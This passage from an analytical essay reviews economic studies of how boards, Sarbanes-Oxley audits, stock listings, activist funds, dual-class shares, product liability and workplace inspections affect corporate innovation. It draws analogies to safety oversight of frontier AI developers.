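The strict board is more willing to intervene, but it overrules her only 10% of the time because it never hears about the flaw. The friendly board overrules her 15% of the time and knows the facts when it does. In this example, the stricter board gives worse advice and monitors less effectively.

Adams (2009) looked for signs of this in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, a survey of every resident director and chief executive of a listed company in Sweden. She contacted 1,796 people, and 628 replied. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors reported taking less part in boardroom discussions. Directors whose chief executive often asked them for advice felt better informed by management and more active in discussions.

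These answers fit the theory but do not confirm it. Directors whom nobody consults may call themselves monitors because they have no other role. On average, directors also agreed that management gave them enough information, although they cannot easily tell what they have not been told.

Adams cites work by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, who used stock analysts' forecasts to judge how hard it was for outsiders to learn about each company. Where it was hard, performance worsened after the company added outside directors. This is a warning for AI developers, whose research few outsiders can assess. It suggests that an overseer's knowledge of the work matters at least as much as its independence.

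If friendliness helps, companies might invent more when directors owe their seats to the chief executive. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* tests this by looking at co-opted directors, who joined the board after the chief executive took office. At a typical company, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, and the association came mainly from those who were formally independent. But causation could run the other way, because a chief executive whose research succeeds keeps her job longer, so more of the directors will have joined after she did.

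Friendliness is also riskier in a safety overseer than in an adviser. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may hear about a dangerous result sooner but still be reluctant to stop the project. A safety committee could instead rely less on the chief executive if it had its own right to read test results and talk to researchers. That would help it learn what staff had already recorded, but it would help less if staff who expected a harsh response ran fewer tests or stopped recording their doubts. Adams and Ferreira's argument would then apply to researchers as well as the chief executive.

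### Directors with different expertise

Independent directors may be lawyers, bankers, scientists or former executives, and counting independent seats ignores these differences. An, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Innovation*, scored boards on six kinds of diversity and found that companies with more diverse boards were more innovative. Diversity of profession mattered most. Companies with more diverse boards also did more exploratory work, moved into unfamiliar technologies, and had more patents that were never cited as well as more that were among the most cited.

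Balsmeier and colleagues found no significant change in either of those tails, so diverse boards seem to be associated with different research from the kind that followed the exchange rules. The link was stronger at companies with complex operations and experienced boards, which An and colleagues take as a sign that diverse boards give better advice. A director who has worked in another field may recognise a promising idea that a board of accountants would reject.

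It is also possible that exploratory companies recruit varied directors because they need their expertise. A company about to enter medical technology will want a doctor on its board, and it will file patents in the new field whether or not the doctor's advice helps.

The choice of control variables adds more doubt. Reeb and Zhao, in *Disregarding the Shoulders of Giants*, gathered 53 articles that each proposed a new explanation for how much companies patent. Most took little account of the others' explanations. When they compared 35 proposed factors directly, Reeb and Zhao found that only about six carried much independent information, including company size, how easily investors can trade the shares, and how many analysts follow the company. Adding these factors to later studies often changed the conclusions. For example, Chemmanur and Tian had reported a general association between antitakeover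 devices and patents, but it was no longer distinguishable from zero after the factors were added.

Reeb and Zhao also warn that natural experiments do not always avoid the problem, because one event can change several causes of patenting at once. Sarbanes-Oxley is open to this objection because it changed boards, audits and disclosure within a few years. Any of these changes might have affected how investors traded a company's shares or how closely analysts followed it.

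A safety committee whose members understand model training could still tell a dangerous experiment from an unfamiliar one, which should reduce needless delays. This is a reasonable inference from how advice works, but the diversity results don't test it, because the directors in those studies were helping the company succeed commercially.

### When an auditor checks the controls

The audit of internal controls under Section 404 is the closest thing in this literature to a required audit of safety procedures. The auditor checks whether the company has adequate procedures and follows them, not whether profits are high or a research project is a good bet. An AI safety auditor might similarly check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether anyone could have ignored the results. The sanction is mainly indirect. If the company has to disclose a serious flaw, called a material weakness,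 its share price may fall or shareholders may sue.

Researchers could measure the rule's effect because companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) of less than $75 million could delay compliance. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, compared companies that did not have to comply with those that did, and found that patents and citations fell significantly in the second group. The decline was larger at companies that were short of money or had a high risk of lawsuits.

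Both patterns are plausible. A company that cannot easily borrow may have to pay for the audit out of its research budget. A company that expects lawsuits has more to lose from disclosing a weakness, so it might avoid new projects that would strain its controls.

Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment*, used the same $75 million cutoff but found no harm. They studied 455 small companies from 2002 to 2005. Companies that had to comply increased their total investment (R&D plus capital spending) by more than exempt companies did. If their managers had turned cautious, their share prices might have become less volatile, but they did not. Banks also lent them more and asked for less collateral, perhaps because the banks trusted their accounts more.

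Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. Research spending can stay steady while patents fall if new procedures make research less productive. Total investment could also rise while R&D falls, if a company spends more on buildings and machines. And 2005 was only the second year of compliance, which may be too early to see the full effect on investment.

But the studies disagree about companies that were short of money. Gao and Zhang found that such companies lost the most patents, whereas Albuquerque and Zhu found that these companies increased investment more than others after Section 404 took effect. At least one study's explanation of how the rule affects these companies must be incomplete. The studies agree more closely about litigation risk, since Albuquerque and Zhu also found better results where it was low.

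Albuquerque and Zhu's comparison may be too favourable to the rule. Their exempt companies had to have a float below $75 million in 2002, 2003 and 2004, so a company that started just under the limit and then did well would have dropped out of the group. The remaining companies would be ones that had grown little, and they would probably have invested less for that reason. This could make the audited companies look better and hide a modest decline in their investment. Albuquerque and Zhu report similar results from a regression discontinuity design, which is somewhat reassuring.

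Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter had made an earlier, broader claim that US companies cut investment and took fewer risks after Sarbanes-Oxley, compared with British and Canadian companies. Albuquerque and Zhu also raise serious doubt about that claim, because they re-examined the data and found that the decline had begun in 1999, three years before Congress passed the act.

### Companies that live on research

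Averages may hide a difference between kinds of company. *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors* (Allen, 2025), given to a congressional subcommittee, describes research on "young life-cycle" companies, which do not yet make a profit, depend on outside money to grow and invest heavily in R&D. They are not necessarily new or small, and their average market value was $564 million in the year the audits began. A frontier AI developer that spends more than it earns fits this description, though on a far larger scale.

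Allen and her co-authors compared young companies required to have the audit with audited mature companies and with exempt young companies. After the audits began, the audited young companies spent less on R&D and produced fewer patents. Their patents led to less follow-on invention, were used in fewer later technologies and covered a narrower range of fields. The researchers detected no improvement in the quality of these companies' accounts. Innovation was less likely to fall at mature companies, and their accounts were more likely to improve.

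The loss could have two causes. One is that compliance takes money away from research. The other, which Allen calls "innovation hindrance", is that formal controls move decisions up the hierarchy, while exploratory research needs people who can try something, fail and try again without asking permission. To separate the two, the researchers controlled for each company's R&D spending. They still found that patents had become safer and narrower, so the cost of the audit does not seem to fully explain the loss.

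This might explain why the results at the $75 million cutoff conflict. A sample of small companies mixes young, research-heavy firms with mature ones, and the average effect depends on the mix. But the exemption depended on size, so the exempt young companies were generally smaller than the audited ones, and the mature companies differed in many other ways. Small and large research companies may have developed differently after the technology crash, regardless of the audits.

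Allen also cites a 2014 review by Coates and Srinivasan, who examined more than 120 studies of Sarbanes-Oxley and found that the evidence did not support a definite conclusion about the act's net effect. Costs such as audit fees are easy to measure, but changes in behaviour and gains in investors' trust are not.

### From financial controls to safety controls

Fees would matter much less to a frontier AI developer than they did to these companies. Researchers have estimated the cost of the rules from how companies hold down their float to stay under the $75 million threshold. Allen cites an estimate that companies near the threshold behaved as if compliance would cost them 1.8% of their market value, or about $1.35 million for a company worth $75 million. Much of an audit's cost is fixed, so the percentage should be far lower at a company thousands of times larger.

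A more serious concern is that safety audits would hinder research. A safety audit would examine the research itself, so it could interfere more than a financial audit, which affects the laboratory only indirectly, through budgets, approvals and record-keeping. The extent would depend on which decisions needed approval. If a developer required a documented review before each large training run and each release, this would affect a few decisions a year. If it required approval for every experiment, it would create the centralised environment that Allen blames for narrower research.

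Who sees the findings affects managers' behavior too. If an auditor's criticism goes straight to the public and lawsuits follow, managers have a reason to avoid work that might produce a bad finding, as Gao and Zhang's result for companies at risk of lawsuits suggests. Managers would have less to fear from a confidential report to the safety committee, but outsiders would then have to trust the committee to act on it.

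## Going public, activist funds and founder voting control

A company that sells shares to the public becomes subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. It also gains outside owners who watch the share price and may press for changes if it disappoints them. This performance monitoring could change what a research company works on. Founders can resist much of it by keeping shares that carry extra votes.

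### Companies that filed to list and then withdrew

Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, so their later patents may look worse even if going public does no harm. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) therefore compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. The study covered nearly 2,000 companies that filed from 1985 to 2003, according to Andrews (2013).

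Companies that withdraw may also differ from those that go ahead, so Bernstein relied on chance movements in the stock market. After filing, a company spends a few months finding investors, and it is more likely to withdraw if the market falls in that time. He compared companies that filed in the same year, using the change in the NASDAQ index over the two months after each filing.

An example shows how this isolates the effect of listing. Suppose a private company's patents receive 1.0 times the usual number of citations for their field and year, and a listed company's receive 0.6 times. Of 100 companies that file before a calm market, 85 list, so the group averages 0.66. Of 100 that file before the market falls, 65 list, so the group averages 0.74. The gap of 0.08 comes from the 20 companies in every 100 that stayed private because the market fell. Dividing 0.08 by 0.20 gives the loss from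 listing, 0.4.

Bernstein found that listing reduced citations per patent by about 40% over the next five years but did not change the number of patents. Market movements could have affected research other than through listing, for example by signalling which technologies were promising. This is less likely because NASDAQ returns outside the two-month window had no effect on later patents.

Almost a third of the withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, so one unusual year heavily influences the estimate. The method also measures the effect only for companies whose decision to go public depended on market conditions. A developer that would list in any market because demand for its shares is so strong may respond differently.

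### Inventors leave and the company buys

Andrews, describing a working-paper version, reports that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The listed companies hired new inventors and bought other companies, and within five years acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios. The acquired patents were better than those the companies now produced themselves.

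Several things could explain the change. Inventors who can sell their shares may no longer need the job, and they own a smaller part of whatever they discover next. Managers may fear losing their jobs and choose projects that are easy to explain to investors. Or the company may use its new money to sell what it has already invented.

Bernstein (2011), an earlier draft, tested the second explanation by looking at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. At these companies, patent quality fell less and fewer inventors left. Combining the two jobs should not directly affect an inventor's wealth, so the result suggests that managers' fear of removal explains part of the decline. Bernstein could not rule out that inventors' weaker incentives also contributed.

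Based on this evidence, a research company that goes public while its founders keep control should lose less than 40% of its patent quality, because shareholders cannot remove the founders. It could still lose researchers, who can sell their shares and start a rival. A frontier AI developer would also find it harder than most of these companies to buy replacement technology, because few others have anything comparable to sell.

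Bernstein (2012), *IPOs and Innovation*, warns against concluding that stock market listings reduce innovation overall. The prospect of a listing may encourage people to found companies, and inventors who leave may do good work elsewhere. However, a researcher who moves to a competitor is still a loss to the original developer's capability progress.

### Owners who discipline and owners who protect

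Once a company is listed, pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions usually buy many of its shares. *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) followed 803 US companies through the 1990s. When institutions owned 10 percentage points more of a company, its patent count, weighted by later citations, was about 7% higher. R&D spending rose by less, so the companies mainly seem to have got more from each research dollar.

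Such owners might help by threatening to dismiss a lazy manager unless she innovates, or by protecting a good manager whose innovative project fails through bad luck. Outsiders who see only the failure will think less of her. An owner who has studied her work can tell that she is competent and keep her, so she has less to lose by trying something new.

Aghion and colleagues used competition to distinguish between these explanations. In an illustrative version of their models, rivals ruin a good manager's new project 20% of the time where competition is weak and 50% of the time where it is strong. Rivals cause an idle manager to lose her job at the same rates. Owners who watch closely also catch an idle manager half the time.

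| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good manager fails and needs protection | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that an idle manager loses her job, without close owners | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that an idle manager loses her job, with close owners | 60% | 75% |
| Extra pressure from close owners | 40 points | 25 points |

Protection is worth more where competition is strong, because good managers fail more often. Discipline adds less there, because rivals already punish idleness.

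The data suggest that institutional owners protect chief executives more than they punish them. In the more competitive half of industries, 10 percentage points more institutional ownership was associated with about 9% more citation-weighted patents. In the other half, the figure was about 2% and statistically insignificant. Companies with more institutional ownership were also less likely to dismiss the chief executive after a fall in profits. That result comes from only about 250 companies, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if institutions mainly punished poor results.

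Institutions might just be good at picking innovative companies. To check this, Aghion and colleagues looked at companies in the S&P 500, an index whose shares many fund managers feel obliged to buy, and the estimated effect became larger. But joining an index should attract funds that hold a broad range of shares and rarely trade, such as index funds, and the same researchers found no link between those funds and innovation. Joining may also bring more analysts and easier trading, two of the factors that Reeb and Zhao found to matter for patents.

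These institutions would have less to offer a company whose founders hold most of the votes. Other shareholders cannot dismiss the founders, so the founders need little protection, and Aghion and colleagues found a weaker link between institutional ownership and innovation where managers were more entrenched. Hired managers would depend on the founders for protection instead. If the founders understand the research, they can judge a failed project on its merits, as the informed owners did.

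Of the results on shareholder monitoring, this one offers the most encouraging analogy for safety oversight. If a chief executive delays a model and the share price falls, shareholders may not know whether she was prudent or incompetent. A safety committee that had read the test results could confirm that she had good reason to wait. This would help her only if shareholders trusted the committee and it was free to say what it knew.

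### Activist funds: efficiency or harvesting

An activist hedge fund buys a stake in a company and presses it to change its strategy, management or payments to shareholders. US companies faced about 1,800 such campaigns between 1994 and 2007. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?* that the targets spent less on R&D over the next five years but produced more patents, and that other inventors cited those patents more often.

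The funds might have made research more efficient, or they might have cut new research while patents from earlier spending kept arriving. Suppose a company starts ten projects a year, and each takes four years and yields one patent in its last year. A fund persuades it to start only five. Patents stay at ten a year for three years and then drop to five. Over five years, the company gets 40 patents instead of 50, but it pays for 130 years of project work instead of 200. Its patents per dollar rise by 23%, even though each project is no more productive than before.

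This kind of harvesting can therefore explain a rise in efficiency but not a rise in the number of patents, so something else must have changed at the companies Brav and colleagues studied. The targets may have begun to patent ideas they had shelved, as companies seem to have done after the exchange rules on independent directors, or their research may have improved.

Inventors who stayed produced more than their counterparts at similar companies, and those who left became more productive at their new employers, which suggests real improvement. The companies also sold patents outside their main fields, and those patents received more citations after the sale, presumably because the buyers could make better use of them. New directors had more experience with technology, and top executives could expect to stay longer, which fits Manso's argument that security encourages long-term work.

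Other results look more like harvesting, or at least like exploitation. The increase in patents came mainly in the core fields of companies that had spread their research widely and then narrowed it. Also, when a company had applied for a patent before the fund arrived and received it afterward, its share price rose by an extra 0.31 to 0.45 percentage points at the grant. Investors apparently expected the company to make better use of an old invention, which is valuable but is not new research.

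The funds chose their targets, so some of the improvement might have happened without them. Brav and colleagues found similar changes where managers had openly resisted, which suggests those managers had not been planning the same reforms. When a fund that already owned shares switched from passive to active status, the company also improved relative to companies where the fund stayed passive. These tests make it more likely that the campaigns contributed to the improvement, but Brav and colleagues don't claim to have proved this conclusively.

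On balance, activists probably made research more efficient at mature companies with scattered projects. It is unclear what became of the lines of research those companies abandoned. Five years is a short time for a missed discovery to become apparent, and the patent data end in 2010, so they cover less than that for a company that a fund targeted in 2007.

Activists can complain to a company whose founders control the votes, but they cannot win a board election there. Such a company should therefore see neither the cuts nor the gain in efficiency. At an AI developer, founder control could protect safety research as well as exploratory work. Safety research may earn nothing for years, so a fund looking for savings would probably question it early.

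### More votes than shares

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes than the other. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, it sold one-vote shares to the public, while Elon Musk and a few insiders hold shares with ten votes each. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, report that Musk has about 42% of the economic interest and more than 80% of the votes. A founder with ten-vote shares needs just over one eleventh of all shares for a majority if the rest carry one vote each. Dual-class shares protect control better than a staggered board, which only delays a buyer who is willing to wait.

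Adams and Ferreira found such structures in about 35% of US listings in 2025, up from 10% in 2000. They found that recent listings with these structures are mostly founder-led technology companies. Family and media companies were more typical in earlier decades, so much of the evidence comes from companies unlike an AI developer.

Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, explain why extra votes might encourage invention. A founder spends years building something that is worth little outside the company. Once it is built, shareholders have a reason to replace him with someone who will take fewer benefits for himself, and a founder who expects this puts in less effort. Extra votes protect him from being replaced, but they also let him take those benefits, which grow as he becomes more entrenched.

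To test this, they followed US companies that switched from one class of shares to two and compared them with companies that kept one. Their data run from 1971 to 2022 and include 186 switches.

| Years after the switch | Change in company value (Tobin's Q) | Change in the chance of having any cited patents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +0.19 | +5 percentage points |
| 4 to 7 | +0.18 | +5 points (not significant) |
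| 8 to 11 | +0.06 (not significant) | +13 points |

The gain in value had mostly disappeared after about ten years, but the gain in patenting had grown. Most of the patenting gain came from companies that began to produce cited patents. Kim and colleagues found no clear change among companies that already had them. A frontier AI developer already does a great deal of research, so it is more like the second group, which suggests that founder control would make little difference either way.

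The cause is also uncertain. The two groups had similar patent trends before the switch, but a founder may seek extra votes because he is planning research that has not yet produced patents. The theory predicts larger effects in industries where equipment and skills are hard to use elsewhere. Company value rose mostly in those industries, but citations rose at least as much in the others.

Companies that gave up their second class of shares later had fewer citations, as the theory predicts. The decline shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues left out companies where a controlling founder or family member had stepped down around the same time. Some of the decline may therefore have come from these departures rather than the change in voting rights.

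### Whether the benefit fades

Other researchers also find more invention at companies with dual-class shares, but not at all companies. Cao, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *The innovation effect of dual-class shares*, studied 362 companies from 1976 to 2006 and found the effect in high-tech sectors and at companies facing a greater threat of takeover. *Essays on Dual-Class Structure and Corporate Governance* (2024), a dissertation at Washington State University, links dual-class shares to more patents at technology companies that went public between 1994 and 2020.

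*Dual-class share structure and innovation* (Baran, Forst and Via, 2023) matched dual-class companies with single-class companies that had similar takeover defences. The dual-class companies had more and better patents, mainly if they were short of money or in very competitive industries. This advantage existed only where the insiders were themselves innovative, and it disappeared within ten years of listing. *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which described an earlier version of the study, put the limit at about five years.

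Baran and colleagues find a benefit that fades, while Kim and colleagues find one that grows. The evidence is less settled than either paper alone suggests. According to Adams and Ferreira, a 2019 draft by Kim and Michaely, which the 2026 paper replaced, also reported that innovation at dual-class companies declined as they aged.

The studies may disagree partly because they start measuring at different times. Baran and colleagues measure from the listing, whereas Kim and colleagues' main test measures from the switch, which could come many years later. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues also compared companies from the time they listed and again found that citations rose faster under dual-class shares, especially at older companies. That comparison does not show that dual-class shares caused the faster rise.

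The choice of patent records may also affect the results. Kim and colleagues explain that a standard database disproportionately misses dual-class companies, so they added patents from a second source. They did this only for companies that had had two share classes at some point, which could have exaggerated the benefit, but they got similar results when they used the second source for every company. The 2026 evidence is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the benefit fades, but it doesn't rule fading out.

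Studies agree more closely that the financial benefit of dual-class shares fades. Adams and Ferreira report that Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found dual-class companies were worth about 14% more than similar companies in the year they listed, but less from the seventh year onward. The initial advantage appeared only where a founder younger than 49 was in management. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on value inconclusive because share structures were not randomly assigned.

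### Founders' votes and a safety overseer's power

Some companies adopt a sunset clause, which ends the founder's extra votes after a set time or when he sells or transfers his shares. If the benefits of this protection fade, a sunset clause would remove it when it is no longer useful. Kim and colleagues object that a founder who knows he will lose control has less reason to put in effort from the start. As evidence, they report that companies with sunset clauses did not lose value when they merged their share classes, while other companies did. But investors may have known when the sunset was coming and already allowed for it in the share price. If so, the result is weak evidence about the founder's effort.

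In Kim and colleagues' model, the founder's private benefits include anything he values that costs shareholders money. A founder who gave up a year's revenue to test an AI model would count as taking a private benefit. His extra votes would let him delay the release, and researchers who measure company value would record the result as a cost of founder control, even if the delay had prevented serious harm to the public.

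The same votes would protect a founder who wanted to release the model without testing it. If founders elect most of the board, they can replace directors who object, so a safety committee has only as much power as they allow. An independent overseer would need rights that the founders' votes could not remove, such as board seats that somebody else fills. Studies of dual-class shares do not show how much such rights would reduce research, because they compare companies controlled by founders with companies controlled by shareholders.

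## Product liability and safety inspections

A founder who controls the votes can replace a director who objects to a release, but not a court or a government inspector. Product liability law lets people sue over injuries from defective products, and workplace inspectors look for hazards that could injure staff. Both exist to prevent harm, so they are closer to safety oversight than any form of performance monitoring. Product liability also gives injured people their own claim, which the Caremark duty does not.

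### Doctors who wanted safer tools

A patient injured by careless treatment can sue the doctor for malpractice. Many US states cap what injured people can receive for pain and suffering, which often makes up a large part of an award. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) examined these caps from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or dropped one. While a cap was in force, inventors in the state filed about 14% fewer patents on medical devices, or about 24 a year instead of 28 in a typical state.

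A doctor who fears lawsuits may buy new technology to avoid being sued, although she may also avoid new technology for the same reason, as many people would expect. In an illustrative version of Galasso and Luo's model, a doctor chooses the tool with the highest benefit to the patient minus the expected cost of a lawsuit. A lawsuit costs her 100 without a cap on damages and 30 with one.

| | Benefit to patient | Chance of a lawsuit | Value to doctor without a cap | Value to doctor with a cap |
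|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool | 50 | 10% | 40 | 47 |
| Safer new tool | 48 | 5% | 43 | 46.5 |
| Riskier, more effective new tool | 56 | 18% | 38 | 50.6 |

Without a cap, an inventor can charge up to 3 for the safer tool and cannot sell the riskier one. With a cap, the safer tool is worthless to the inventor and the riskier one is worth 3.6. A cap therefore changes which tools are worth inventing, and total invention could rise or fall. In the model, total invention falls if the existing tool is risky enough, because most new ideas are then safer than it and lose value when lawsuits become cheaper.

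The data fit this prediction. About one in five surgeons and orthopaedic specialists faces a malpractice claim each year, and patents in those fields fell by about 17% under a cap. Patents did not change significantly in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3% of practitioners face a claim each year. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change either, so a general slump in the states with caps is unlikely to explain the drop.

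Galasso and Luo also report that caps reduced patents of middling quality but had no significant effect on the most cited fifth. They suggest that the two effects cancel out for the best devices. The null result is weak evidence that caps didn't affect breakthroughs, because the estimate for the top fifth is consistent with anything from a 36% fall to a 10% rise.

The decline occurred almost entirely among inventors living in the state with the cap, which is odd because device makers sell nationally, so a cap in one state should affect inventors elsewhere too. Galasso and Luo attribute this to practising doctors, who face the lawsuits themselves and help to invent about a fifth of devices. In the years for which they could identify these doctors, patents involving doctors fell by about 35%, while the decline in other patents was smaller and not statistically significant.

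The result also depends heavily on a few states. Sixteen states adopted a cap. The six with the most device patents lost 22 to 52 patents a year relative to similar states without caps, while the other ten lost about one on average. However, patents rose in Texas and Ohio after they dropped their caps, which makes coincidence less likely.

### Lawsuits over five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont, which earned only a few thousand dollars from these implants. Some of the joints broke up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

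DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and several other large suppliers left the market. In a survey a few years later, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had caused most of the lawsuits. After 1990, patents on the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to patents on other devices. Companies of all sizes patented less, and both rarely cited and highly cited patents declined. Applications to sell the highest-risk class of implants fell by about half.

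Patenting might have fallen even if suppliers had stayed, because patients lost confidence in implants or implant makers feared being sued themselves. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad. The American companies' implant patents fell significantly relative to the foreign companies'. If patients had lost confidence, the number of implant operations might also have fallen, but there was no detectable drop. Device makers told Congress that the shortage of materials was to blame, but this is weaker evidence because they were asking for legal protection for their suppliers.

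Congress provided that protection in 1998 by exempting companies that supply only raw materials or components. Within four or five years, American implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices. They did not rise above it, which suggests the missing inventions were lost and not just postponed.

### Who pays, and what they can change

Greater liability increased invention in one study and reduced it in the other. Doctors could reduce their risk of being sued by buying safer tools, so their fear of lawsuits increased demand for such inventions. DuPont did not design the implants and had little expertise in judging them, so it could protect itself only by leaving the market or by making implant companies bear the cost.

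Charging more for the polymer could hardly have solved the problem, because DuPont's legal costs came to about $25,000 for each of the 1,605 people who sued, while each implant contained five cents' worth of polymer. Implants were such a small part of DuPont's business that leaving the market cost it almost nothing, and its own polymer research did not decline. But implant makers lost their materials, and a safer design did not help them because suppliers refused to serve any maker of permanent implants.

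Frontier AI developers could be in DuPont's position, because they supply general-purpose models to many smaller companies. If a start-up used a model to give medical advice, harmed patients and went bankrupt, the patients might sue the model's developer. A developer that feared this could refuse to serve medical companies. Those companies would then invent less, but capability progress might barely slow, just as DuPont's withdrawal did not slow polymer research. Capability progress would be more at risk if chip makers or cloud companies were liable for models trained on their equipment, because they could refuse to supply the developer.

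A developer sued over its own model is more like a medical device company sued over its own device. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*. While a company was fighting lawsuits over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. These periods lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after they ended. Applications for other types of device did not fall. The company's patenting did not detectably slow, and devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

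One reason for the delay may be that plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. The lawsuits seem to have affected product releases much more than the research behind them. The comparison is imperfect because people sue over products that are already in trouble, whose makers may have had fewer new products to launch anyway. But Galasso and Luo got results in the same direction using two regulatory changes that altered the chance of a lawsuit. The finding on patents is less certain than the one on releases, because lawsuits affected only 28 of more than 2,000 types of device, and a small loss of research in so few fields would be hard to detect.

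### Inspectors who chose workplaces at random

Unlike most lawsuits, an inspection can come before an injury. It is hard to measure whether inspections work because inspectors often visit places that have just had an accident, where injuries tend to fall afterwards even without a visit. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited.

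Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% ranges, converted from logarithms, are 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. Inspections therefore very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The estimates for the companies' finances come from Levine's (2012) congressional testimony, which has the same title. The range for closures in the next table is calculated approximately from the share of companies that closed by 2006, which was 4.4% of inspected companies and 5.6% of the others.

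| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |
| Closures | −1.2 percentage points | −4.2 to +1.8 points |

The evidence on employment is strong, and a fall of more than about half a percent is unlikely. But the study could have missed an 8% fall in sales, which would be serious for many companies. It could also have missed a rise in closures of nearly two percentage points, about a third of the comparison group's closure rate.

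Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor's review rated its causal evidence only as "moderate". The regulator chose workplaces to inspect at random, but the researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to pick a comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces to visit.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did select workplaces by lottery, with 13,251 workplaces in the sample. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The programme had no significant effect on sales, employment or survival. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never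 inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected later, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also found that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

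These results make it less plausible that safety checks usually damage a business, but none of the researchers measured invention. The Californian companies had 34 employees on average and worked in hazardous industries, and probably few of them did much research. Inspectors enforced established rules about known hazards. Someone inspecting a new AI model would have fewer such rules to apply, so the inspection could take longer and its result would be harder to predict.

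### The Porter hypothesis

In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, and that the gains sometimes cover the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to reduce it may discover a cheaper way to make its product. On this view, a good rule sets a target and lets companies decide how to meet it.

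An obvious objection is that a company should adopt a profitable process without a rule requiring it. The hypothesis is more believable if managers leave profitable work undone, as the protected managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study seem to have done. Managers at a frontier AI developer are less likely to do this, because rivals would soon overtake the company.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is only that rules encourage inventions that help companies comply, even if the companies end up poorer. The malpractice study supports this version, since liability increased demand for safer devices. Research on environmental rules offers less support. According to Galasso and Luo, Jaffe and Palmer found in 1997 that companies facing higher compliance costs spent more on R&D but did not necessarily produce more patents.

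Even Porter called in 1990 for an overhaul of American product liability, which he considered "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". The malpractice result suggests he was wrong about liability in general, but the implant lawsuits fit his description well.

Some of the strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from France, where companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a health and safety committee, fund a works council that represents employees, and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that the share of companies with patents normally rose with company size but dropped among companies just under 50 employees. Companies usually invented more when foreign demand for their products grew, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

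Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules have the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profit. Suppose a company has 49 employees and earns €10,000 of profit per employee, or €490,000. If a small improvement to its product lets it hire one more person, its profit rises to €500,000, but the tax now applies and leaves it with €487,000, which is €3,000 less than it earned before the improvement. A breakthrough that lets it grow to 60 employees would still raise its profit, to €584,400 after the tax. This is consistent with their finding that the rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones.

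Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. This figure is much less certain than the drop just below the threshold. Most of the estimated loss comes from companies with well over 50 employees, and the researchers infer it partly from patenting rising more slowly with size among those companies. Other differences between small and large companies could cause that slower rise, although the researchers did not find the same pattern in British or American data.

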